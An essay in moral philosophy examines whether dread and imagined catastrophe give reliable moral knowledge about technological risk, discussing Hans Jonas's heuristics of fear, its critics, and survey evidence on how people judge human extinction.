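# Fear and Imagined Loss as Sources of Moral Knowledge about Technological Risk

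## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People judge dangerous technologies partly by calculation and partly by feeling, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much the feeling helps. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people discover what they value by imagining and fearing its loss. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology, holds that moral emotions reveal features of a risk that calculation misses. Psychologists have found that strong fear makes people pay less attention to how likely a disaster is. If all of them are right, it is hard to say whether someone who felt no fear would judge the risk of catastrophe better or worse than other people do.

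### Two technologies

Suppose a country has to adopt one of two technologies, equally useful and equally cheap. Technology A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Technology B cannot have such an accident, but it is certain to kill 150 people a year, say through pollution.

We can compare A and B by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results. This gives (0.0001 × 1,000,000) + (0.9999 × 0) = 100 deaths a year for A and 1 × 150 = 150 for B. By this measure, A is safer by 50 lives a year. Over a century, there is about a 99 percent chance that A kills nobody, while B is certain to kill 15,000 people. A also poses less risk to each person. If the country has 100 million inhabitants, all equally exposed, each has a 1 in a million chance of dying from A in a given year and a 1.5 in a million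 chance of dying from B.

Many people still recoil from A. According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2015), in *Fear Of Dread Risks*, they are frightened by the thought of many people dying at once. The same number of deaths spread over the year causes little anxiety.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates five technical meanings of "risk", including the unwanted event itself, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The last of these entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines. In ordinary speech, a risk is a bad thing that may or may not happen. It is less confusing to keep "risk" for that sense and call the calculation "expected value", which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The figures of 100 and 150 are expected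 values if every death is an equal loss and nothing else matters. Kasperson et al. (1988) pointed out that if risk were only probability multiplied by severity, society should be indifferent between a rare large harm and a frequent small one whenever the products match. They added that most people have a wider idea of risk than that.

### What the recoil might rest on

Whoever picks B pays 50 expected deaths a year to be rid of the catastrophe. That could be a sensible purchase.

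A million deaths at once may be worse than a million separate deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar argument about much larger numbers, which *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses at length. He compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200. The expected deaths are the same, but he thinks that losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. If he is right, expected value can favor B once simultaneous deaths are given more weight. The adjustment needed is small, since A and B break even if a million simultaneous deaths count as 1.5 million separate ones. That is not unreasonable for an accident that might also destroy a city's hospitals and government.

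Roeser (2012) gives a different reason in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*. People have time to reduce a chronic danger such as road traffic, but a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop once it starts and may harm future generations. This is a good point about real technologies, but it changes the example. If engineers could cut B's toll by a third, B would also kill 100 people a year, and the two technologies would tie.

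A demographic argument for fearing sudden losses more looks weaker. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, simulated populations that lost the same number of people either at once or over ten years. The sudden loss usually took away more years of life in total, because the population also lost all of those people as potential parents from the start. They conclude that it is reasonable to fear the sudden loss more. But in their simulations the disaster happens just as the slower risk begins, so the disaster's victims die earlier on average. A's accident is as likely to come late as early, so it is doubtful that the result carries over.

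Other people who choose B may reject the rule of adding up deaths weighted by probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk notes, that rule forbids anyone who counts deaths equally to prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, because the first option has 0.001 expected deaths and the second has 0.0005. Some critics regard the extra avoidance of large disasters as ordinary caution and think a rule that forbids it is wrong.

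Or they may have the probability wrong. Anyone who treats 1 in 10,000 as if it were 1 in 6,000 will find B safer by arithmetic alone. An onlooker who sees only the choice cannot tell this person from one who believes that mass death is especially bad, or from one who has thought hard about irreversible harm. The choice of B could reflect a mistake or an insight, and much of the dispute about fear and risk is about how to tell which.

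The recoil is also less common than talk of dread suggests. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. (Choosing B goes further, since B's average is higher.) They reviewed the studies that asked people to make such choices for society and found more evidence against this aversion than for it. In one study of the London Underground, only 20 percent of 222 respondents agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. A study that described nuclear accidents did find the aversion, but a study of road deaths did not, so it seems to matter what A is. Most of these studies asked about fewer than a thousand lives, which limits what they can show about a choice involving a million.

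### Dread and other emotions

Dread is strong fear of a harm that a person sees as catastrophic, deadly and beyond their control. A dread risk is an unlikely event that would kill many people at once, such as A's accident. Bodemer and colleagues call B a continuous risk.

Dread can be entirely selfish, so it is not always a moral emotion. A moral emotion is directed at something of moral concern, and *The Moral Emotions*, a psychological account, ties the term to the welfare of society as a whole or of people other than the one judging. Fear for others qualifies, as do compassion for victims and indignation at whoever exposed them to the danger, but fear for oneself does not. In the example, fear for oneself would also point the wrong way, since B is more likely to kill any given person.

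What an emotion is remains in dispute. On the feeling theory, which William James put forward in 1884, fear is the awareness of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. The standard objection is that fear of a bear is about the bear, and a sensation in the chest is not about bears. On the judgment theory, to fear something is to judge it dangerous. That restores the bear, but it makes trouble over the passenger who sincerely judges flying to be safe and is terrified anyway, since this passenger must now hold two contradictory judgments. Mice feel fear as well, and presumably lack the concept of danger. The perception theory handles both cases: fear presents its object as dangerous much as sight presents a straight pencil as bent, whatever the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) has the example of a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon,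 which a visitor can know to be safe and still feel to be dangerous. Critics answer that nobody is irrational for seeing a bent pencil, while there is something irrational about a fear that one knows to be groundless. They also observe, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, that it makes sense to ask for somebody's reasons for being afraid, and that sensory perception does not seem to depend on reasons in that way. (A further family of theories identifies emotions with a readiness to act.)

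What a fearless person lacks depends on what fear is. If fear is a bodily sensation, such a person could know everything about the danger and lack only the racing heart. If fear is a judgment, anyone who judges something dangerous already has the essential part of fear. Only the stronger versions of the perception theory make fearlessness seem like a kind of blindness. They hold that some values are as inaccessible without emotion as colors are without sight, while weaker versions allow other ways to gain the same knowledge.

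An emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so it is fitting to fear a shark alongside a swimmer but not a convincing replica, even though the swimmer has good evidence that it is a shark. Whether an emotion is useful is a separate question. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, mentions a scuba diver whose panic makes her want to get out of the water but also makes it harder for her to surface safely. Her fear may still fit the danger. Ferguson adds that fit can also concern how much fear one feels. How much fear fits A depends on how danger is measured. If danger is probability times harm, people ought to fear A about two-thirds as much as B. If the scale of the worst outcome itself adds to the danger, they ought to fear A more, perhaps much more.

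### A judge without dread

A judge without dread is a person or machine that can represent a catastrophe and its probability but does not fear it. Such a judge can report that A's accident would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year.

A being that feels no dread can still know about good and bad. Others may have taught it that deaths are bad, that a million are worse than a thousand, and that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent. It is somewhat like a color-blind shopper who has learned from friends that ripe tomatoes are red. Its knowledge may be quite good, but it came from people who do feel dread, and may include their mistakes.

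A judge without feelings need not be reckless either. Pessimism means expecting bad outcomes more than the evidence warrants, but caution is a way of choosing, so a judge can be cautious by following a rule. One such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A judge following maximin would compare a million deaths with 150 and always pick B, the option with 150, without any feeling about either outcome.

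It is a separate question whether taught values can guide someone who feels no fear. Roeser describes patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who lost the capacity for emotion through brain damage. They scored as well on intelligence tests as before and still knew in the abstract that one should not lie, steal or kill. But they no longer knew how to behave in concrete situations, and in a gambling experiment they took risks that other people would not accept. This suggests that people can learn a value without being guided by it. It does not show that everyone who lacks fear would have this problem, because the patients' brain injuries may have taken away more than fear.

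### Four measures of judgment

"Worse or better" could mean several things when the judgment concerns an unlikely and enormous harm. Four of them matter most:

1. Getting probabilities right. Does the judge treat 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000, and become less concerned if engineers bring it down to 1 in a million?
2. Responding to the size of a harm. Does concern grow as the possible toll rises from a thousand to a million?
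3. Noticing moral features other than size, for instance whether the people at risk consented and whether they share in the benefits.
4. Being moved to act, once the judgment is made.

Two imaginary inspectors review technology A. One dreads an accident and puts its yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected toll 1,000 deaths, ten times too high. But her dread also leads her to ask whether the people living downwind ever agreed to the risk, and she presses the ministry until it pays for a second containment wall. Her colleague feels no dread, correctly calculates the expected toll at 100, files the figure and does nothing more. He judges probability better, but she has noticed and done more. The example doesn't show which of them responds better to the size of the harm, since she might have felt just as much dread about an accident that would kill only a thousand people.

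Both halves of the story have some support. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that when a possible loss stirs strong emotion, people tend to take excessive precautions even if the loss is very unlikely. But Roeser cites research on climate change to argue that emotional engagement motivates people more than detachment does. The measures also interact. An inspector who acts vigorously on a tenfold error may spend money on A that would have saved more lives elsewhere, so her success on the fourth measure makes her failure on the first worse. And a fearless colleague with a checklist about consent and a standing order to report what he finds might do as well as she does on the third and fourth. An overall verdict therefore needs an answer on each measure and a view of how much each one counts.

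No single kind of evidence covers all four. Philosophical arguments bear mostly on the third. They can show what fear might reveal that calculation would miss, but not how often this happens. Surveys and experiments test the first and second directly, but the disasters in them are hypothetical, and few respondents have any practice in choosing for a whole society. People with damaged or reduced emotion are the closest human equivalent to a judge without dread, but they have often lost other capacities too. The historical record contains real deaths and other real losses, from too much fear as well as too little, but nobody can rerun it without the fear. With formal decision theory, we can work out what follows from a rule such as expected value or maximin for any judge, fearful or not, and so how much of the caution that dread produces could come from a rule instead. Language models have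 learned about catastrophe from the writing of people who dread it. Their answers can show how they weigh probabilities and death tolls, but not whether they feel anything, so counting them as judges without dread is an assumption.

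## Jonas's argument that fear reveals what we value

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, emigrated in 1933, fought against Nazi Germany in the British army and later taught in New York. He made his case for fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. In it he asked what people owe to a distant future that they now have the power to ruin. The book found an unusually wide audience for a work of philosophy. According to his memoirs, quoted by Ferguson, members of every party invoked his name in the West German parliament.

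Jonas proposed that people find out what they must preserve by imagining its destruction and letting themselves fear it. He called this method the heuristics of fear. By "heuristics" he mostly meant discovery, rather than the mental shortcuts the word often refers to now. Ferguson points out that the word comes from the Greek for "discover".

### What technology changed

The argument begins with a historical claim. In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture that largely reappears in the book's first chapter, Jonas (1972) observed that the old moral rules concern people alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor" is about someone nearby and alive. Nature seemed too large to damage, and the sea's fish seemed inexhaustible. People left the remote effects of their actions to chance or providence, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for them.

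The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate for generations and often cannot be undone. Each step takes place in a world that earlier steps have changed, so experience is a poor guide. People's power to act has also outgrown their ability to predict the consequences. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to learn what they can about remote effects, and that their ignorance of the rest is itself a reason for restraint.

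He thought that existing moral theories could not cope with this. Under Immanuel Kant's test, a person must be able to will the principle of their action as a law for everyone without contradiction. Jonas argued that a generation could pass this test while securing its own happiness in a way that left no later generations, which would be monstrous but not self-contradictory. He therefore added a new imperative, addressed mainly to governments, that the effects of what people do must be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He admitted that logic could not prove this imperative and that its ultimate ground would have to be metaphysical.

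The word "genuine" matters because Jonas wanted human beings to remain recognizably human as well as survive. Nobody has a complete description of what remaining human involves, and fear is supposed to help fill in what is missing.

### Learning from an imagined loss

Jonas held that evil is much easier to perceive than good. It is more direct, people disagree about it less, and it intrudes on them even when they aren't looking for it. In a passage that Hiroshi Abe quotes in *Global environmental studies, the precautionary principle and homo respondens*, Jonas compares the human essence with truth and freedom, whose value we would not know if we knew nothing of lies or unfreedom. We learn what is at stake "only when we know that it is at stake". Jonas concluded that moral philosophers should consult our fears before our wishes.

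The 1972 lecture contains an example of the method, which Jonas had not yet named. Jonas imagines that biologists have abolished aging and nobody dies. Births would have to stop too, leaving a world of old people with no children and "no surprises". Imagining this world leads him to value something that people rarely list among the goods of life, the constant arrival of newcomers who see everything for the first time. He then sees that mortality, which had seemed simply evil, protects this good.

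Jonas did not expect this extreme ever to come about, and for his purpose it doesn't have to. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that moralists usually try out known principles on particular cases, whereas Jonas invents cases in order to find unknown principles. A principle found in this way can be certain, Jonas thought, even if the case is improbable. He gave Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an example of a fiction with this use. (Günther Anders, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Samuel Scheffler are other philosophers who have drawn lessons from imagined catastrophe.)

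Jonas's claim that we know a value only when something threatens it is too strong if taken literally. Parents do not need a child to fall ill to know that they love it. More plausibly, threats make people notice values they had overlooked, and Jonas's method requires only this weaker claim.

It is also unclear whether the fear or the value comes first. To see a world without children as a loss, one must already care about children, novelty, or something else missing from it. Jonas had made much the same point in an earlier book. In *The Heuristics of Fear*, Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) quotes his remark that diagnosing an emergency requires some idea of what would not be one, just as the idea of sickness implies the idea of health. This is compatible with the claim that fear reveals what we value if fear brings out a value that people already hold but have never put into words. We would still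 have to ask whether we are right to hold that value.

### Two duties and a rule about forecasts

One of the two duties Jonas drew from the method is to visualize the long-range effects of technology, with the help of a science of hypothetical prediction he called "comparative futurology". Because the harms have never happened and may resemble nothing in human experience, imagined evils must take the place of experienced ones.

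The other duty is to summon a feeling that fits what one has visualized. Thomas Hobbes built his political philosophy on the fear of violent death, which comes without effort, but hardly anyone is frightened by the fate of people who will live centuries from now. In 1972 Jonas wrote that fear fails for the distant prospects that matter most, and wondered whether anything but awe of the sacred could replace it. In the book, he answers that people must teach themselves to feel a "spiritual" fear on behalf of others. He was thinking more of the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet than of nuclear war, because people readily fear nuclear war.

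Jonas concludes that when predictions about matters of this size conflict, we should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss, because the stakes are so high and our predictive knowledge is so poor. He bases this rule on the principle that nobody may ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" on the outcome of an action.

The 1972 lecture suggests why Jonas made this ban absolute. All obligations presuppose that there are people to have them, so humanity's survival can't be traded against other goods. *technology philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes the ban as a check on the belief that the human lot must be improved at all costs.

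Technology A, with its 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, falls outside Jonas's ban because humanity would survive the accident. If the accident would instead kill everyone, the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1 percent, and Jonas would forbid the technology. He would also forbid it if engineers cut the yearly chance to 1 in 10 billion. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, writes that the probability of the worst case is not decisive for Jonas, and mere possibility is enough. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Under that principle, he says, governments take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more.

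Abe reports the French economist Olivier Godard's complaint that people who reason this way treat the worst case as certain. That is not quite fair, because someone can base a decision on the worst outcome without believing it will happen, as a follower of maximin does. Still, the ban applies just the same after the engineers make the technology a million times safer, so a judge who followed it to the letter would do very badly at responding to probabilities.

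### Discovery, evidence and motive

It is easy to run together three different claims about fear:

- Fear discovers a value. We recoil from an imagined world and learn that we cared about something missing from it.
- Fear is evidence of danger. If something frightens us, it is more likely to be dangerous.
- Fear moves us to act. People who feel afraid do more about a threat than people who merely know about it.

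These claims need different kinds of support. A fiction can reveal a value, so the claim about discovery does not depend on how probable the scenario is. Fear is evidence of danger only if it occurs more often where there is danger than where there is none. Whether fear moves people to act is a question for psychologists.

Jonas clearly made the claims about discovery and motive, but he was more careful about evidence. "What is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared", he wrote, and he left the forecasting to scientists. He had little choice, because a fear that people produce on purpose cannot show them how likely the danger is. Similarly, pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the alarm works, not whether the house is on fire. The priority of the bad prognosis is a rule about what to do when forecasts conflict, not a claim that doom is probable, so it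 would make sense even if most prophecies of doom were false.

Jonas conceded that his method was "surely not the last word in the search for goodness", but he thought it "an extremely useful first word". He left the last word to a philosophical theory of why humanity ought to exist. Franzini Tibaldeo rightly corrects readers who suppose that Jonas derived responsibility from fear. But he goes too far in taking the heuristics of fear to supply only an emotional motive for acting responsibly, because Jonas said that we consult our fears to learn what we really cherish.

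Jonas thought that even the best proof of a duty would not motivate people who could not feel its force. Ferguson replies that this begins to sound like armchair psychology and leaves little room for people who respond to reasoned argument without emotion. Fear can also paralyze people, or turn into despair or stubborn denial. Jonas wanted fear to lead to courageous responsibility, but he said little about how it would do so.

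If Jonas is right, dread should help people notice moral features and act on them. He gives no reason in his argument to think that it helps them judge probabilities. He also asks people to feel fear that fits the size of the harm they imagine, which assumes that they can make their fear grow with the number of victims.

### Can there be a duty to fear?

A duty to fear looks like a mistake if people can only have duties they are able to carry out, because nobody can feel afraid on command.

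Ferguson separates several meanings of "you ought to be afraid." It may mean that fear fits the facts, or that fear would be useful. It may also mean that a good person would feel fear, so that staying calm shows a defect of character. Ferguson thinks Jonas meant all of these, but Jonas also demanded that people make themselves feel it. The activist Greta Thunberg made a similar demand at Davos in 2019, when she told her audience she wanted them to panic.

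Ferguson explains the duty to fear using Aristotle's definition of fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future harm. Imagination is at least partly under our control. We can dwell on a bad outcome, ask pessimistic "what if" questions, or refuse to think about the matter. So the duty to fear becomes a duty to use our imagination in a certain way. Ferguson gives the example of a driver who once barely avoided a collision and calls up the memory when approaching the same intersection. He adds that such exercises can stand in for fear even when they don't fully produce it.

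This rescues the duty from incoherence, but if the duty is to imagine, then someone who does so conscientiously and stays calm has fulfilled it. Jonas's second duty then becomes a more vivid version of his first, and a judge who feels no dread could perform much of it.

Ferguson also thinks such demands can be socially useful. If a friend tells me that I ought to share a group's fear, I have some reason to check whether my calm fits the facts, whether it is useful and what it shows about me. That seems right, but people in a groundless panic make the same demand and apply the same pressure, so any benefit depends on how well I check.

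### Whose fears, and fears of what?

Jonas wrote about what "we" cherish but said little about who "we" are. Ferguson asks whether children should fear the gradual destruction of the planet, and whether the duty to feel such fear is as strong for people with little power or for those who find emotional exercises unusually hard.

It is also unclear whose recoil should guide us. When Jonas imagined the abolition of aging, he recoiled from a world without youth. Another person might imagine a husband or wife dying at seventy of something biologists could have prevented, and recoil at least as strongly. Franzini Tibaldeo mentions that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who favors enhancing human beings through technology, has criticized Jonas as a conservative. By Jonas's method, both fears reveal something people value. But we cannot use the method to decide which fear should give way, which is one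 good reason to treat fear as a starting point.

Fear can also count against precaution. Suppose a government, afraid for the future of humanity, stops a line of biological research that would have produced the only vaccine against a later plague, and the plague kills everyone. We can imagine this in detail and be frightened by it. The bad prognosis for the research is a reason to stop it, but the bad prognosis for stopping is a reason to continue. If both prognoses are possible, the ban on staking humanity's existence seems to rule out both choices. Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle. Jonas could reply that his ban concerns the hazards of action, and that to stop research is to refrain from acting. But a government that closes laboratories has plainly acted, and the distinction would make no difference to the plague's victims.

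Jonas had a better answer available. He said that hope and daring should lead at some times, but not in his own, and he ended the book with Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault one is more prone to. On this view, people should favor fear because their society is overconfident about technology. That may well have been true in 1979, but finding out whether a particular society is overconfident at a particular time requires looking at how it has treated past dangers, not summoning more fear.

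Jonas argued that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. "To have been wrong may be their merit", as Dinneen quotes him. That is sometimes true, but the record of past warnings is hard to interpret because a false alarm and a successful warning both end without disaster. To tell them apart, we have to work out what would have happened if nobody had given the warning. One simple check is whether anybody changed what they were doing, since a warning that nobody acted on cannot have prevented a disaster.

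### The charge of authoritarianism

Jonas doubts that comfortable people would give up much for future generations, and he is willing to think about forcing them. He suggests that a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might deal with an ecological crisis better than capitalist democracy could. He praises Marxism for its ability to inspire frugality. He even considers Plato's "noble lie", deceiving citizens for a good purpose.

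The historian Richard Wolin accuses Jonas of flirting with "educational dictatorship". The political theorist Kerry Whiteside argues that Jonas's reliance on environmental science could lead to authoritarianism, because most people find the science hard to understand and are unwilling to limit themselves, so someone else will have to decide for them.

Dinneen replies that the passages about tyranny are themselves an exercise in the heuristics of fear. In his view, to get people to restrain themselves while they still have a choice, Jonas describes the regime they may otherwise end up needing. Franzini Tibaldeo similarly reads the passages as provocations about something to avoid no matter what. The book gives both readings some support, since Jonas wrote that the change should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and hoped that the grim truth might inspire people without the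 need for lies.

His memoirs are harder to read as describing a nightmare in order to prevent it. In a passage that Ferguson quotes, Jonas recalls having stated "unambiguously" that certain limits on freedom would be essential to survival. He suggests that democracy and individualism are not the most suitable forms of government and life for the challenges ahead, and he mentions that the philosopher Karl Popper had publicly accused him over such views. The objection is at least partly right about Jonas's politics.

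It does less damage to his method. The heuristics of fear support tyranny only with the added premise that free citizens will not restrain themselves, which fear for the future does not establish. In 1972 Jonas complained that elected governments answer only to present interests, because "the non-existent has no lobby". That is a real weakness of democracy, but a parliament could appoint someone to speak for future generations without giving up elections.

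The more serious danger is that a government might use fear to mislead its citizens. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make faraway dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on guard, but Ferguson stresses that Jonas gave this task to the citizens themselves. A person who imagines a catastrophe to find out what she values knows that she made it up, so the thought experiment is harmless. If her government tells a noble lie and presents the same catastrophe as a forecast, she may agree to enormous sacrifices because she misjudges how likely it is.

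### Reaching the same values without dread

Jonas found his values through fear, but a judge who felt no dread could still follow his argument for preserving humanity, because fear is not one of its premises. Jonas held that living things have purposes, that being able to have purposes is good in itself, and that human beings, the only beings who can take responsibility, must ensure that responsibility continues to exist in the world.

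Abe objects that Darwinian biology does not support the purposes that Jonas saw in nature. Dinneen also points to an endnote in which Jonas admitted that his basic axiom exploits "a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. A judge who had no preference for purpose over purposelessness would have no reason to accept the axiom. But that preference is not fear, and a fearless judge might have it or acquire it from others.

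We also seem able to identify many of the more specific values without fear. The argument about aging, for example, does not depend on it. If nobody dies, births must stop, and there will be no more newcomers. Anyone who knows that people value newcomers can conclude that people would lose something. The person judging needs imagination to trace these consequences, but can do so calmly.

The difficult cases are those in which nobody has yet named the value. In his lecture, Jonas asked whether schools should give children drugs that make them want to learn. Suppose the judge's list of human goods includes knowledge, health and contentment, and the drugs increase knowledge and contentment without harming health. The judge approves. A mother might recoil from the idea before she can say why. When she thinks it over, she realizes that she wanted her son to become interested in things for reasons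 of his own. Once she has said so, anyone, including the judge, can add this to the list.

Another mother might recoil from a new vaccine the same way, think it over, and find nothing behind the feeling except unfamiliarity. The judge, who feels no dread, would not have had to work through that reaction. Sadness or indignation, instead of fear, might also have sent the first mother looking for the same reason, so a judge who lacks only dread may miss little. But a judge who lacks every such reaction has to rely on values that other people have already put into words, and those are least likely to be complete when a technology is unlike anything people have lived with before.

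## Imagining the loss of humanity, and how well people foresee their feelings

Jonas asked people to picture the ruin of humanity and to feel accordingly. Günther Anders (1902–1992), an Austrian philosopher and political activist, doubted that anyone could do this well. According to Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Anders thought people can now make things whose effects they can neither imagine nor feel, a mismatch he called the Promethean gap.

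Anders wrote in 1956 that we can build hydrogen bombs but cannot properly imagine what they would do, and can kill hundreds of thousands of people but cannot mourn them enough (quoted in Dawsey 2026). In a text that Aphelis reproduces, he wrote that "we are unable to conceive what we can construct". According to Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, he blamed ordinary limits on the imagination rather than wickedness. These limits had caused no trouble before, since someone who throws a spear, for example, can picture everything it will do. Anders thought the people in charge of nuclear weapons had the same limits as everyone else.

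Anders's remedy was to have the courage to be afraid. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction to make ourselves feel as much fear as "the magnitude of the apocalyptic danger" calls for. This is strange advice from someone who thought our capacity to feel is too small. People can stretch that capacity a little at best, and no effort would make anyone's fear proportionate to a nuclear war. If Anders is right about the limits of feeling, which later experiments on numbness to large numbers also tested, a person who dreads extinction differs less than one might expect from a judge who feels no dread, because both have to rely mostly on knowing the size of the harm.

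### Treating the catastrophe as certain

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who teaches at Stanford, thinks the trouble comes from how people picture time. We imagine the future as branching paths, some of which avoid the disaster, so it always seems possible to switch to a safer one later. In *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), Dupuy proposes "enlightened doomsaying", in which we treat the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, look back from it, and ask what we could have done.

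An obvious objection is that nobody can prevent what is certain to happen. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of the book, quotes Dupuy as wanting people to predict catastrophes "so that they will not come true". A prediction that prevents the catastrophe turns out to be false. Dupuy knows this. His *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) starts from Jonas's remark that prophets of doom speak in order to be proved wrong. It also discusses the biblical prophet Jonah, who ran away rather than foretell the destruction of a city. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah foresaw that the people would repent and God would spare them, leaving Jonah a false prophet.

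Jonah could have avoided the problem by saying that the city would fall unless its people repented. That warning would have remained true even if they listened. Dupuy's case for going beyond conditional warnings must be that they do not motivate people enough, a claim that experiments could test.

His method shares a weakness with Jonas's ban, because anyone who treats the accident with technology A as certain will give it the same weight however unlikely engineers make it. Looking back from an imagined disaster may be a good way to find precautions, but to decide which are worth taking, we also have to consider how likely the disaster is.

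### Scheffler's two scenarios

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler used imagined catastrophe to study what people value now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that the earth and everyone on it will be destroyed thirty days after their own deaths. He then asks whether they would carry on with their projects, whether scientists would still look for a cure for cancer, and whether couples would still want children.

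Most people would be dismayed, but perhaps only because the disaster would kill their children and friends. Scheffler removes this explanation in his other scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Human beings have become infertile, so no more people will be born, but nobody dies early. In a passage quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lecture handout, James describes a world of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise", where people lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature.

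Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. His afterlife conjecture is that people who expected no such afterlife would stop caring about many of the things they care about now. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political reform and having children among the things people would probably stop caring about, and art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and drink among those they might.

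Scheffler infers that we are less egoistic than we suppose. Everyone knows they will die, yet most people keep working and making plans. If they would stop on learning that humanity was about to end, then the existence of unborn strangers matters more to them, in this respect, than their own survival does. Few people would have listed this among their values, so it is the kind of discovery Jonas hoped imagined loss would produce.

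Cancer research may take decades to pay off, so it has little point if there will be no patients, but dinner doesn't depend on future people in that way. Gray argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* (2017) that much value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018), Travis Timmerman distinguishes how people would react to the news from how they ought to react. He thinks there might be enough worthwhile projects left for a person's life to be as good overall as before, though lamenting the end of humanity could still be appropriate.

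Another problem is that humanity will presumably end some day, leaving a last generation with no successors. If having no successors takes away much of the value of their lives, it is not clear why the generation before should take comfort in them. Scheffler could answer that people need to expect a long future for humanity but not an endless one. That seems plausible, though he would then need to say how long is long enough.

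A more basic worry is that nobody has observed the reaction the argument depends on. Mark Johnston, reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, calls it "our supposed reaction". A novelist imagined it and readers find it convincing, but they are predicting how they would feel in circumstances unlike any they have known.

### How bad people judge extinction to be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a simpler question to more than 2,000 people. They adapted it from the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked participants to rank three outcomes:

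- (A) There is no catastrophe.
- (B) A catastrophe immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population.
- (C) A catastrophe immediately kills 100 percent.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked them whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Someone who counts only deaths should choose A and B, since with 8 billion people alive, B has 6.4 billion more deaths than A, while C has 1.6 billion more than B. But someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose B and C, because the survivors in B could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose B and C as finding extinction uniquely bad.

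Parfit thought that the second difference was greater, but he correctly expected most people to disagree. Only 23 percent of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers also tried four other versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of people, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, participants read that if humanity survived, it would recover and enjoy a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way".

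Percentage who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

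The data in the last column come from only 65 people, recruited largely through a newsletter and social media groups for people with such concerns.

The response to the reminder is the most interesting result for Jonas's duty to visualize remote effects. The reminder was only that survivors could recover and have a long future, whereas extinction would leave no future. Participants could have worked this out from the original question, yet the share roughly doubled in both countries. The reminder drew their attention to something they had overlooked. It was not especially frightening, and a person who felt no dread could also have taken it into account. The response to the promise of a very good future is harder to interpret because the promise supplied new facts. A participant who had doubted that the survivors would recover, or that their descendants would be happy, had good reason to answer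 differently.

Schubert and colleagues think that strong feeling for the victims makes people focus on the deaths and neglect the lost future. The zebra and sterilization versions fit this explanation, since both were meant to weaken that feeling. But neither comparison measured emotion, and people may simply think of zebras as a species and of human beings as individuals. Among Americans, the effect of sterilization was also too weak to rule out chance. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for Jonas, because a vivid picture of billions of people dying might make it harder to notice what else would be lost.

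The sterilization version is also close to Scheffler's infertility scenario, but it gives his view only modest support. Over half the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the step from no sterility to 80 percent was bigger than the step from 80 percent to the end of the species. Scheffler could fairly reply that they were judging the outcomes from outside and were not asked whether they would lose interest in their own lives.

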